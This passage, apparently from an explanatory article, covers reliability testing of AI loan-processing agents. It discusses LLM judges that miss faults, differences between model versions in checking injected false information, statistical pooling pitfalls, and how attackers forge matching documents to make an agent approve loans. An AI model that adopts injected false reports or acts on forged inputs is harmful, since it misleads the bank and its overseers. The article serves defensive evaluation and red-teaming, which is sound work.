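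Another judge, adapted from the failure-diagnosis tool AgentRx, caught 93% of adoptions when the contradicting evidence appeared before the agent used the false information, but only 9% when that evidence never appeared. With that judge, a pipeline that never rereads its records could look safer than one that does.

Agreement between judges can also be misleading. The two main judges in *From Logs to Faults* agreed on 94% of their decisions about individual stages, but most stages had no fault, so the judges could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.72 overall but only 0.27 for the encoding stage, where natural faults were rare. The researchers did not compare the test labels with independent human labels. When they reviewed 64 training runs in which the judges had objected only to unsupported statements in a correct answer, they changed 19 of the labels.

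### A new model version

An estimate applies to the model that the bank tested. In the test with the false report of success, He and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same company:

| Model | Runs in which evidence appeared before first use |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 of 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 of 25 |

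A bank that switched from Luna to Terra would keep its pipeline, tools and prompts but lose almost all the checking that had protected it.

Pooling the results of old and new versions can hide such a change. Suppose a bank's 200 runs include 150 on an old model that fails 2% of the time and 50 on a new one that fails 8% of the time. The total will reach the nine-failure threshold only about a quarter of the time. If the bank counts the new model's 50 runs separately, four failures are enough to cast doubt on the 2% prediction, and the new model will produce at least that many 57% of the time. The bank should restart the count whenever the model changes, and repeat the injection tests before the new version handles real loans.

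### Attackers choose their faults

All these checks cover only accidental faults. An attacker looks for the fault that works best, so a failure rate averaged over random faults is not an upper bound on the attacker's success rate.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to alter a payslip. For 990 of them, the loan agent wrongly approves 1% of applications, and for the other ten it wrongly approves 90%. Random injection would give an average failure rate of 1.9%, but an attacker who knows one of the ten would succeed 90% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which alterations work best, but can submit 100 applications with randomly chosen ones, has an 85% chance of at least one approval. The attacker also decides how often to try, so the bank can't estimate its risk by multiplying the failure rate by a natural fault frequency.

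An attacker may also remove the evidence that would expose an accident. For example, a bank statement can expose a misread payslip, but a forger can change both documents. In a comparable test, He and colleagues made the authoritative record agree with the injected fault. The false report of success was then adopted in all 56 runs, up from 47, and the wrong item option in all 25, up from 22.

A good back-test gives little reassurance about attacks, because a year without attacks is not evidence that one would fail. The bank needs a separate test in which skilled people search for the most damaging alteration, given a stated amount of time and access. They then measure how often the alteration they found succeeds on fresh runs. This rate is an estimated lower bound on the success rate that an equally capable attacker could achieve.
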